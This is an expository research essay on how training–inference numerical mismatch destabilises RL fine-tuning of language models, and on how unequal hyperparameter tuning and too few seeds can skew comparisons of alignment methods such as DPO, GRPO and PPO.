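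Large ratios between the training and inference engines' probabilities for a token tend to occur where the model is unsure. Suppose the training engine's odds for a token are twice the inference engine's. A formula in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) then gives a probability ratio of 1.9 if the training engine assigns the token 10 per cent, but only 1.01 if it assigns 99 per cent. In safety training, the opening words of a response to a borderline request are probably among the uncertain tokens, because they often determine whether the model refuses.

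### How a small bias accumulates

Policy-gradient methods assume that responses are sampled from the same probabilities that the training engine differentiates. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, with a single weight $z$ that raises the probability of A. The training engine gives A a probability of 0.50, but the inference engine, which samples the responses, gives it 0.51. Every response earns a reward of 1, so training should favour neither token. Each sampled A pushes $z$ up by 0.5 and each B pushes it down by 0.5. If both engines gave A a probability of 0.50, these pushes would cancel on average. Here the average push is $0.51\times0.5 - 0.49\times0.5 = 0.01$ in favour of A.

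A single push of this size is harmless. But the framework then copies the weights to the inference engine, which again favours A slightly more than the training engine does, and the next update goes the same way. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this drift. In general, write $g_t$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, $R$ for the reward or advantage, and take averages over tokens from the inference engine:

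$$\mathbb{E}[R\,g_t] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}[g_t]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(R,\,g_t)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The drift is zero when the engines agree. Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to high rewards. GRPO shrinks the drift by subtracting the group's mean reward, but does not remove it, because advantages average to zero over the whole group and not at each point within a response. After a mistake in a response, for instance, the expected advantage is negative.

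Supervised fine-tuning is not sensitive in this way because its training text stays fixed, so no feedback loop can form. Developers routinely train one model on another's output. DPO on a stored set of preferences should be insensitive for the same reason. If GRPO does worse than ordinary DPO in a comparison, its inference engine may therefore be the cause, since only GRPO is exposed to the mismatch.

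### The VeXact experiments

Zhong and colleagues built VeXact to measure the effect of the mismatch by itself. VeXact is an inference engine whose log-probabilities match the FSDP training engine's bit for bit. It uses the same model code and adds numbers in a fixed order. They then trained models in the verl framework with either VeXact or ordinary vLLM, keeping the algorithm, data and settings the same.

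The first experiments used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could mask the effect. The larger run used 64 GPUs to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems. Validation reward was measured on AIME 2024.

| Run | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
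| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first and began to deteriorate after step 280. Stopping it early would have preserved the 0.293 but still left it far behind the exact run. A smaller model without experts, Qwen3-1.7B, was also much more stable with VeXact.

The GRPO experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and several updates per batch. The denominator of GRPO's ratio is the older policy's probability, which the framework can get in two ways. With *recomputation*, the training engine calculates the probability of the response again. With *bypass*, the framework uses the value that the inference engine recorded while sampling.

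With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, the reward sank to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. The loss did not spike comparably in the bypass run, so someone watching only the loss could have missed the failure.

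Recomputation fails because its ratio leaves out the probabilities under which the tokens were sampled. Bypass uses the right denominator, but the gradient still improves the training engine's version of the model, which may not improve the inference engine's version. To test this, Zhong and colleagues checked whether updates moved token probabilities in the intended direction, up for a positive advantage and down for a negative one. In the first ten training steps on GSM8K, 17.3 per cent of tokens moved the wrong way with the ordinary engine and none did with VeXact. The zero is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update that raises the probability of one good token can lower that of another even when the engines agree. The contrast between the engines is more informative than the exact percentage.

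During the first 700 steps of the recomputation run, averaged KL measures stayed close to those of the healthy run, although the reward was already falling. Zhong and colleagues had computed these measures from GRPO's ratio, whose numerator and denominator both come from the training engine under recomputation. The measures therefore showed how far the training engine's probabilities had moved from their earlier values, not how far they were from the inference engine's. In one of the measures, positive and negative values also cancel. Even without cancellation, averaging hides rare large errors. For example, ten tokens with a mismatch of 1 in a batch of 100,000 raise the mean absolute mismatch by only 0.0001. The problem was visible when Zhong and colleagues split the tokens' contributions to the loss by the sign of the advantage, because the mismatch shifted the two groups by different amounts.

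The GRPO result held with three seeds, on a second dataset and with a Llama model. However, better training arithmetic might explain part of the gain, because VeXact also supplies its own kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU) to the training engine.

An experiment by Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, makes that unlikely. They switched PyTorch's compilation on and off separately in the two engines. Compilation merges neighbouring operations, so some intermediate results that would otherwise be rounded to BF16 stay in 32-bit precision.

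| | Training compiled | Training not compiled |
|---|---|---|
| **Inference compiled** | stable | collapsed |
| **Inference not compiled** | collapsed | stable |

Runs were stable when the modes matched and collapsed when they did not, so neither mode was better in itself. This pattern is hard to explain except by disagreement between the engines.

These experiments all used mathematics problems with checkable answers. The mechanism does not depend on the subject, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is when a learned reward model scores harmlessness.

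### Making the engines agree

Researchers can reduce the mismatch or correct for it afterwards. The overheads in the table come from different hardware and models, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Remedy | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | generation takes 1.6 to 2.1 times as long |
| Deterministic tensor parallelism, including batch-invariant kernels | 22 to 63% more generation time |
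| FP16 in both engines | no loss of speed, risk of overflow |
| 32-bit inference with BF16 training | generation nearly 3 times slower |
| Aligned rounding, one region | 0.9 to 2.0% more training computation |
| Aligned rounding, three regions | 5.3 to 10.9% more training computation |
| Importance sampling | up to one extra forward pass, about a quarter of training computation |

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman in He's test were identical. Generating 1,000 short sequences took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better attention kernel. He then made the training engine match the generation engine. The reward collapsed partway through training when the engines differed and no correction was used, but training went smoothly with either exact agreement or importance weights. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic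 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes similar kernels in SGLang, a production engine. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QaRL*, judged an average twofold slowdown too great and instead used similar low-precision arithmetic in both engines, with a correction for the remaining difference.

Batch-invariant kernels do not help when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues arranged the additions within and between GPUs as one fixed binary tree, which reduced the twelve answers per problem to one. In GRPO runs on GSM8K with inference spread over four GPUs, the model solved 73 per cent of problems with the tree, 68 per cent with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60 per cent with neither. All three runs used the same algorithm, though a 13-point gain would usually be taken as evidence that a new method works.

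FP16 is much simpler to adopt. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that switching both engines from BF16 to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. They tested algorithms on 1,460 problems that the starting model solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. Plain GRPO collapsed in BF16, while even a basic policy gradient reached about 99 per cent accuracy in FP16. Training in FP16 requires loss scaling, which multiplies the loss so that small gradients do not round to zero, but the main frameworks include it. Values may still overflow in very large models.

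Ke and colleagues kept BF16 and changed only where the training engine rounds. Keeping intermediate values in 32-bit form during the calculation that encodes token positions prevented collapse in four Qwen-family models. Yet this change reduced the average KL divergence between the engines by only 3 to 22 per cent in the three models where they measured it at fixed weights. The size of the average mismatch therefore does not reliably indicate whether training will collapse. Adding precision in the training engine can also increase the mismatch, as it did in two of the three models when only a different part of the computation used 32-bit values.

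For mixture-of-experts models, a framework can record which experts process each token during generation and use the same ones in training. In *Relax (2026)*, this reduced the probability mismatch by about 38 per cent. The reward followed the same path with and without this technique, so a measurable mismatch does not always harm a run.

### Correcting the updates instead

Importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by $w_t = \pi_{\text{train}}/\pi_{\text{infer}}$ without changing either engine. In the two-token example, A gets a weight of $0.50/0.51$ and B a weight of $0.50/0.49$. The average push becomes $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$, so the drift disappears.

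The weakness is that a few weights can be enormous. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues estimated that an exact correction could make the bound on the gradient's error more than twenty times as large as with no correction. Practical versions therefore truncate weights at a maximum $C$, often 2 or 3, or mask those above it, applying the limit either to single tokens or to the product of all the token ratios in a response. The limit brings back some of the bias, and a fixed limit affects uncertain tokens most. With $C = 2$, if the training engine gives a token a probability of 99 per cent, truncation starts when its odds for that token are about 100 times the inference engine's. At a probability of 10 per cent, truncation starts at only about 2.1 times. Yu and colleagues instead tighten the limit as the model becomes more confident, which gave the best average accuracy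 on all three models they tested.

Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift without ratios, by subtracting the expected gradient $\mathbb{E}[g_t]$ from each token's gradient. When they made the inference engine less precise, this method matched or beat importance sampling, and its advantage grew with the mismatch.

Published results disagree about which correction works. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 tests, truncating token weights only delayed the collapse, and masking whole responses prevented it. But in *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, of the corrections they tried, only token-level truncation prevented collapse. The two groups used different models, data, limits and numbers of updates per batch, any of which might explain the difference. Using VeXact as a reference, Zhong and colleagues came closest to the exact run when they used token-level truncation and also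 rejected responses whose total mismatch was too large. They add that without such a reference, choosing the limits is largely guesswork.

Whether a framework turns on a correction by default matters more when researchers speed up generation with 8-bit numbers. Qiu and colleagues gained 10 to 20 per cent in speed on an 8-billion-parameter model and 30 to 50 per cent on a mixture-of-experts model. The smaller model's accuracy stayed close to its BF16 level when they used truncated weights as the correction, but dropped noticeably without them.

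### Is a lower learning rate enough?

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch is more an optimisation problem than a precision problem. Their Qwen3-4B-Base run collapsed at around step 300 with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while a rate of $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small for much longer. The learning rate should have made little difference if rounding alone determined the mismatch. They suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects. An FP16 run also collapsed, so using FP16 does not always prevent the problem.

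Their remedy uses a jump in average response length as a warning sign. In both models they tested, the average rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. They multiply the step at which this happens by about 1.8 to set a decay interval, then halve the learning rate after each interval, down to a minimum of a tenth of its initial value. This prevented collapse in BF16 and FP16, and it also rescued a run in which masking had failed.

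The result shows that adjusting the learning rate can be enough to keep a run stable. It does not show that the mismatch is unimportant, because Ke and colleagues' baseline also collapsed at $10^{-6}$, while their runs with zero mismatch were stable at that rate. Collapse seems to need both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it, so removing either can prevent it. Zhang, Li and colleagues derived the factor of 1.8 from the same two models on which they report its success, so it should be tested on other models.

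A lower learning rate doesn't correct the direction of the updates either. In the paper's analysis, the penalty from noise falls with the square of the learning rate, while useful progress and the effect of bias fall roughly in proportion to it. Halving the rate therefore reduces noise relative to progress but leaves the ratio of bias to progress about the same.

This schedule could also confound a comparison of methods. If answers grow longer sooner under method A than under method B, A's learning rate starts falling earlier. The two methods then differ in learning rate as well as objective, even though both configurations use the same scheduler.

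### When tolerance looks like a better method

Suppose a researcher compares methods A and B using vLLM and BF16, and B's training collapses. A may have the better objective, or it may only be better at tolerating the probability mismatch between the generation and training engines in this setup. Qi and colleagues' results show how much the second explanation can matter. The table gives the highest training accuracy each BF16 run reached before it collapsed.

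| | verl | Oat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% | 84% |
| GRPO with token-level truncation | 82% | 88% |

Truncation improves GRPO by 9 points in verl and 4 in Oat, another training framework. Moving plain GRPO from verl to Oat improves it by 11 points, so a researcher who ran plain GRPO in Oat and GRPO with truncation in verl would conclude that truncation hurts performance. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap between frameworks to different distributed-training backends, though they did not test this separately. When they trained in FP16, the differences between algorithms became "almost indistinguishable".

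Tolerating this disagreement is still an advantage for someone who has to use those engines. A claim such as "A is more stable than B with this version of vLLM in BF16" may be true and useful. It would be wrong to present it as a claim about the methods in general, because the advantage may disappear when another laboratory changes the precision or the next release rounds at a different point in the computation.

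Two methods can face different amounts of mismatch if their responses differ in length. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of response length. If method A teaches short refusals of 200 tokens and method B teaches explanations of 1,000 tokens, the bound is 25 times as large for B. The actual error may grow much more slowly, but B's training could still become unstable for a reason unrelated to how well it teaches safe behaviour.

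### What to log, and an ablation that separates the explanations

The most important thing to log is each sampled token's log-probability from both the generation and training engines, computed with the same weights and sampling temperature. The training engine has to compute its value before the update. If generation runs ahead of training, some responses come from older weights, so the log should also identify the checkpoint that produced each token. Otherwise, differences caused by weight updates would be counted as numerical mismatch. The fixed-batch test can compare the engines before training, but the mismatch can grow later, so the log has to cover the whole run.

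From these values, the researcher can plot several quantities at every step:

- the mean of $\delta_t$ with its sign, which can reveal a consistent bias
- the mean and maximum of $|\delta_t|$, and a high percentile such as the 99.9th
- the total mismatch per response, alongside response length
- the mean mismatch for tokens with positive and with negative advantages
- the share of tokens or responses that a correction truncated or discarded

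Qi and colleagues saw the difference between the engines grow before or during a collapse, as did Zhang, Li and colleagues. The flat KL curves in the VeXact study are consistent with this because they compared the training engine with its own earlier version. The configuration should also record each engine's version, precision, number of GPUs and compilation setting. For a mixture-of-experts model, it helps to log how often the engines select different experts.

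A researcher can tell from the logs that B had more mismatch than A, but not whether the mismatch caused B's lower score. To test that, the researcher can reuse the four-group design for comparing backends, this time with ordinary and exact rollouts. The numbers below are invented.

| Harmful answers | Method A | Method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| Exact rollouts | 5% | 6% | 1 point |

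Here, 5 of the 6 points depend on the mismatch. If A still led by 6 points with exact rollouts, its advantage would come from something else, perhaps the method itself or a better-suited learning rate. Either conclusion requires repeated runs in all four groups.

Exact rollouts may be too slow or unavailable for a large model. Switching both engines to FP16 is a faster substitute, provided the logged mismatch falls, but it isolates the effect of the mismatch less well because FP16 also changes the training arithmetic. Researchers could still run the four-way comparison with exact rollouts on a smaller model from the same family.

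A researcher can also increase the mismatch deliberately, for example by generating in 8-bit precision with no correction. If A's lead grows with the mismatch, part of that lead probably comes from A tolerating mismatch better. Marek and Ryabinin took a similar approach to comparing corrections, because they struggled to find natural mismatches severe enough to separate the best corrections within a few GPU hours. With a mild mismatch, their uncorrected runs did as well as the corrected ones for 800 steps. A short pilot run that doesn't collapse is therefore weak evidence that the mismatch will stay harmless in a longer run.

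## Tuning every method equally and repeating the runs

A comparison can be unfair even if every method uses the same backend and exact rollouts. The researchers may have tried forty settings for their own method and one for the baseline, which gives their method a much larger tuning budget (the number of configurations tried before reporting a result, and the compute they use). Or they may have trained each method only once, and one of them may have done better because of a lucky seed.

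### How much one setting can change the result

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much DPO's results depend on the learning rate and $\beta$ in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models in TRL, keeping all other settings fixed within each sweep. Of their eleven benchmarks, four use a language model to judge chat responses, and seven are fixed tests of abilities such as mathematics and common sense. One chat measure is an Elo rating, on which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss.

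At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of 16 DPO settings differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best would win 84.5 per cent of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over the supervised model it started from, which corresponds to a 73.3 per cent win rate. The worst settings scored below the starting model, so someone who happened to pick one of them could report that DPO makes models worse.

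Each setting had only one training seed, so part of the 295-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is noise, but noise is unlikely to explain most of it. If all 16 settings were equally good, the gap would average 3.5 standard deviations between runs. A 295-point gap would then require a standard deviation of about 84 points, nearly half of DPO's gain. The order of two settings ranked next to each other is much less certain.

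Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, saw the same sensitivity in Mistral-7B on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Of the $\beta$ values they tried for DPO, only 0.01 did fairly well. The others lowered the score substantially, in some cases below the starting model's. Mahadik and colleagues also found 0.01 best at every Qwen3 size when they averaged all eleven benchmarks. It was the lowest value in their grid, so the optimum may be even further below TRL's default of 0.1.

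### Settings that work for one model or dataset and fail on another

Researchers often avoid tuning by copying settings from a smaller model or an earlier project. To test this practice, Mahadik and colleagues compared the rankings of nine settings on the chat benchmarks at each Qwen3 size. The rankings agreed between the two smallest models (a rank correlation of 0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82), but all six correlations between a small and a large model were negative (−0.13 to −0.72). Noise in single runs would tend to pull such correlations towards zero rather than make them negative.

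A copied setting's regret is 0 if it is the best of the settings compared and 1 if it is the worst. Measured by the average score across all benchmarks, the setting chosen at 1.7 billion parameters had a regret of 1 at 4 billion.

The preference data mattered as much. The table gives the learning rate and $\beta$ of the best of the nine settings for each of two datasets, Dolci-Instruct-DPO and UltraFeedback.

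| Model size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's best used on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's best used on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | $1\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
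| 14B | $1\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. Run length may be part of the reason, along with the content of the data, because one pass over Dolci took about 2,031 updates and one over UltraFeedback took only 469. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is 0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback, so the shorter run may have needed larger steps. That would not explain why the best $\beta$ also differed.

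These results complicate the common practice of comparing datasets under the same training settings. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained models on five preference datasets and held all training parameters constant, which they say allows a fair comparison. TuluDPO had the highest average score, 1.9 points ahead of the runner-up with a Llama model and 1.0 ahead with a Qwen model. The constant settings may have suited TuluDPO better than the others, and if they included the number of epochs, larger datasets also got more updates. Winning with both models counts in TuluDPO's favour, but we can't tell from these runs whether tuning the settings for each dataset would have changed the order.

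A shared hyperparameter value can do little harm on one kind of data but greatly reduce performance on another. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, uses $\gamma$ to set how far the preferred response must score above the rejected one. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied $\gamma$ on Pythia-2.8B in *ξ-DPO*. On pairs with a small reward gap, the win rate was 3.2 per cent at $\gamma = 6$ and 49.5 per cent at $\gamma = 1$. On pairs with a large gap, where they also used a larger $\beta$, it only moved from 31.5 to 30.2 per cent.

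### The score used for tuning

In Mahadik and colleagues' sweeps, validation loss (the training loss on held-out preference pairs) was a bad way to choose between settings, although it takes the least compute. Picking the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed tests. A random pick would do about as well if the scores were evenly spread. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

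One possible reason is that $\beta$ appears inside the loss, so losses at different values of $\beta$ are not on the same scale. But even when learning rates were compared at a fixed $\beta$, the correlation with the benchmark average ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Liao and colleagues also saw similar training curves and in-domain validation results for settings whose MT-Bench scores differed sharply.

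The best learning rate also depends on the benchmark. At 4 billion parameters, the best rate for the fixed tests was $2\times10^{-6}$, five times the best rate for chat. Researchers therefore have to tune each method on the quality they are making a claim about. For a safety claim, this would be the rate of harmful answers, which none of the eleven benchmarks measures. They also need to set a minimum level of helpfulness, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would win. The final test should not reuse the tuning prompts.

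### Three rules for equal tuning

Researchers who say that they tuned two methods equally may mean quite different things.

| Rule | What the methods share | Which method can gain an unfair advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Same values | learning rate, $\beta$, batch size and so on | the one that the values happen to suit |
| Same number of trials | for example, 16 configurations each | the one with fewer settings to search |
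| Same compute | total GPU-hours, including tuning | the one whose software is faster |

Using the same hyperparameter values is the easiest rule to check, and it makes sense for testing one small change within a method, but it works badly for comparing different methods. The same $\beta$ restrains the policy to different degrees in DPO and IPO, and SimPO's $\gamma$ has no counterpart in DPO. The learning rate means the same thing in every method, but a value that is right for one loss can be too high for another.

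Giving each method the same number of trials lets each use values that suit it, but methods with more settings get a coarser search. A grid of 16 trials covers four values each of two settings, or only two values each of four settings. The ranges also matter, because 16 trials won't help if the ranges contain no good values.

Under the compute rule, a method that takes longer to run gets fewer trials. If a PPO run takes four times as long as a DPO run, the same budget allows 16 DPO trials but only 4 PPO trials. This is the right comparison for a laboratory that has to decide how to use its GPU-hours. It is less suitable for showing that one objective is better than another, because next year's software may halve the time a PPO run takes.

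For most claims about methods, giving each method the same number of tuning trials and reporting the GPU-hours used seems the best default. The search ranges should be wide enough that no method's best value lies at the edge. Researchers who want to make claims about compute efficiency can add a comparison at equal compute.

With early stopping, researchers can try more settings within either budget. In Mahadik and colleagues' runs, the ranking after 30 per cent of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Training 16 settings to that point and finishing only the best four takes as much compute as $16\times0.3 + 4\times0.7 = 7.6$ full runs, instead of 16. The same stopping rule should apply to both methods, though it may still discard good settings for a method that learns slowly at first.

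### Counting the trials in Pre-DPO

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) report their search ranges in *Pre-DPO*. The method trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then starts again from the original model and runs DPO with the trained model as the reference. They searched in two stages. For DPO, they tried seven values of $\beta$ at one learning rate, then four more learning rates for each of the two best values, which makes $7 + 2\times4 = 15$ trials. For SimPO, they listed two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$. If they tried every combination, and again four more learning rates for the two best, that makes $2\times6 + 2\times4 = 20$ trials.

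Those counts follow the paper's appendix. In the main text, only the best value goes on to the second stage, which would make 11 trials for DPO and 16 for SimPO. Pre-DPO needs a tuned reference model before its own search can begin. If that search used the same ranges as DPO's, a Pre-DPO score required 30 trials in total when the reference came from DPO and 35 when it came from SimPO.

Pan and colleagues checked whether the extra training explains Pre-DPO's gain. They trained DPO for two epochs, which is as much training as Pre-DPO's two rounds of one epoch. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, was 35.2 per cent for the longer DPO run and 39.3 per cent for Pre-DPO. This is good evidence that longer training alone does not produce the gain. However, the comparison doesn't equalise the tuning, and their list of tuned settings has no entry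 for the two-epoch run.

Their chosen values also show why the search ranges matter. For both base models, the best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.005, the smallest they tried, and DPO trailed SimPO by 10.5 to 13.1 per cent on Llama and by 24.8 to 34.7 per cent on Qwen. On the two instruction-tuned models, the best $\beta$ was inside the range and DPO was slightly ahead. Pan and colleagues suggest that SimPO's length normalisation helped more on the base models' data, where paired responses differed more in length. A smaller $\beta$ might also have narrowed the gap. SimPO could also have gained from a wider search, since its best $\beta$ was always the larger of the two values tried.

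### What the best of many noisy trials is worth

More trials raise the reported score even if no setting is better than any other. Suppose that methods A and B are equally good, their settings make no difference, and each trial's score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher runs $n$ trials and reports the highest. Its expected value above the true score is

$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

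where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $x$. For 4 trials this gives 1.03, and for 16 trials 1.77. With 16 trials for A and 4 for B, A therefore leads by 0.74 on average. It comes out ahead in 80 per cent of such studies, because the best of all 20 trials is equally likely to be any of them and 16 belong to A.

If the rate of harmful answers varies by 4 points between runs, A's lead from extra trials is about 3 points. Repeating the whole study does not remove this lead, because A has 16 trials every time. A moderate difference in the number of trials matters much less, since the best of 20 exceeds the best of 15 by only 0.13 standard deviations.

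The remedy is for the researcher to pick a setting for each method, then train both again with new seeds and report only the new runs. This removes the effect of luck in the search from the score but keeps any real improvement from tuning. Settings do differ in quality in practice, so A's larger search would still give it a real advantage. Because that advantage comes from tuning, the researcher has to report the number of trials next to the result.

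### The dispute over DPO and PPO

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or outperformed PPO in their tests, and many developers adopted it. Xu and colleagues (2024) challenged the result with an argument and experiments in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*

Their argument uses three possible responses. Annotators prefer the first to the second, and the third never appears in the data or in the reference model's outputs. DPO's loss depends only on the first two, so a policy can minimise it while giving the first response a probability of 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9. PPO would not produce this policy, because its KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives the third response a positive probability. The example proves that a bad policy can minimise DPO's loss, but not that training usually finds one.

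In their experiments, PPO performed best once they had identified the implementation choices it needed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) then compared the methods across many datasets and evaluations, and also varied PPO's reward model and training prompts. PPO again performed better overall, but the choice of preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

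The dispute was partly about tuning. PPO has a reward model, a value network and a generation stage to configure, so an untuned PPO baseline will probably do badly. Poor tuning can hurt DPO too, as in Huang and colleagues' summarisation study, which reused PPO's $\beta$ for DPO. PPO also trains on responses from the current policy, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset, so PPO's lead could come from its objective or from its fresher data.

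### When the winner depends on the compute

A comparison at equal compute gives a ranking for one budget only. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, instead fitted a curve to each method's score as compute increased:

$$R(C) = R_0 + (R_\infty - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ is the starting score and $R_\infty$ is the ceiling the method approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the method has made half of its total gain, and a larger $b$ means a steeper rise.

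Suppose two methods start at 0.20 and both have $b = 1$. One has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain at 1,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the faster method leads 0.35 to 0.30. The two are equal at 5,000, and by 16,000 the slower method leads 0.54 to 0.48. Two laboratories with different budgets could therefore correctly publish opposite rankings.

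Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to produce such curves, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Some popular methods that did well with little compute fell behind with more. Replacing DAPO's loss with either of two newer ones raised the ceiling considerably. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the training-inference mismatch, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Three ways of normalising advantages, including those of GRPO and Dr. GRPO, performed about the same. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

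*ScaleRL*, a recipe assembled from the best choices, shows what this approach can achieve, but few alignment researchers could copy it. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early results made them unstable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that longer responses and larger batches raise the performance ceiling but slow early progress, so researchers running a short pilot would tend to reject them. The formula also assumes that the score only rises, but with a learned reward model, the quality researchers care about can fall while the reward keeps growing.

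### Random selection in online DPO

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but has the current policy write new responses for labelling, which removes one of the differences between DPO and PPO. Since labels cost money, several researchers have proposed labelling only the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested one such method, active preference learning, which picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the response pairs that differ most in DPO's implied reward. The baseline picked pairs at random. Both used the same prompts, starting model, number of labels and 625 training steps, with three training seeds.

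Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate over random selection. Each round of labelling and updating also took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. If the comparison had fixed compute instead of the number of labels, random selection could have run for many more rounds.

The results vary widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. The table gives the harmlessness results for Gemma-2B with three judges, as means and standard deviations. The last column is the change in accuracy on general benchmarks.

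| Judge | Selection | Win rate | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | random | 0.79 ± 0.32 | −12.4 ± 14.1 |
| DeBERTa | active | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Beaver | random | 0.55 ± 0.20 | −9.6 ± 15.9 |
| Beaver | active | 0.76 ± 0.20 | 0.1 ± 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | random | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | active | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |

The random runs with the Beaver judge have a mean of −9.6 and a standard deviation of 15.9. Two seeds that lost almost nothing and a third that lost about 28 points would produce these figures. In that case, someone who ran only one seed would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing no problem. Oh and colleagues describe a Gemma run with this judge that had stopped answering by step 500. All 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the run's win rate had risen above 0.70. An empty response is harmless, so a safety score alone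 would not reveal the failure.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may protect fragile models from such collapses, but three seeds are too few to establish this. If a method collapses in one run out of five, there is a 51 per cent chance that three runs will all look normal, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Researchers should publish each seed's result for failures like these, because the mean of −9.6 does not describe any of the three runs.

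### Training seeds and decoding seeds

The *training seed* fixes the randomness of a training run, such as the order of the data, so changing it means training another model. The *decoding seed* fixes how answers are sampled from the finished model during testing, so changing it only requires repeating the test. Papers that report "five seeds" do not always specify which kind.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, studied the effect of decoding seeds by testing nine released models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, scores of the same model varied by 5 to 15 points. They call this variation a standard deviation, but independent sampling on 30 questions cannot give a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper figure is probably a range. They recommend averaging at least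 ten test runs. Published results for the models they surveyed were based on between 1 and 64 runs.

In retests of several 1.5-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning, the gains fell within the range of the original model's own scores. Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better. The retests covered only one released model per published recipe, so repeated decoding could not show whether training with the same recipe again would give a similar model.

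The sampling temperature alone changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise choosing the best temperature for each model, which requires more tuning trials. This advice suits tests of ability better than tests of safety, because users can often set the temperature themselves and a harmful answer is a failure at any temperature.

### How much safety scores vary

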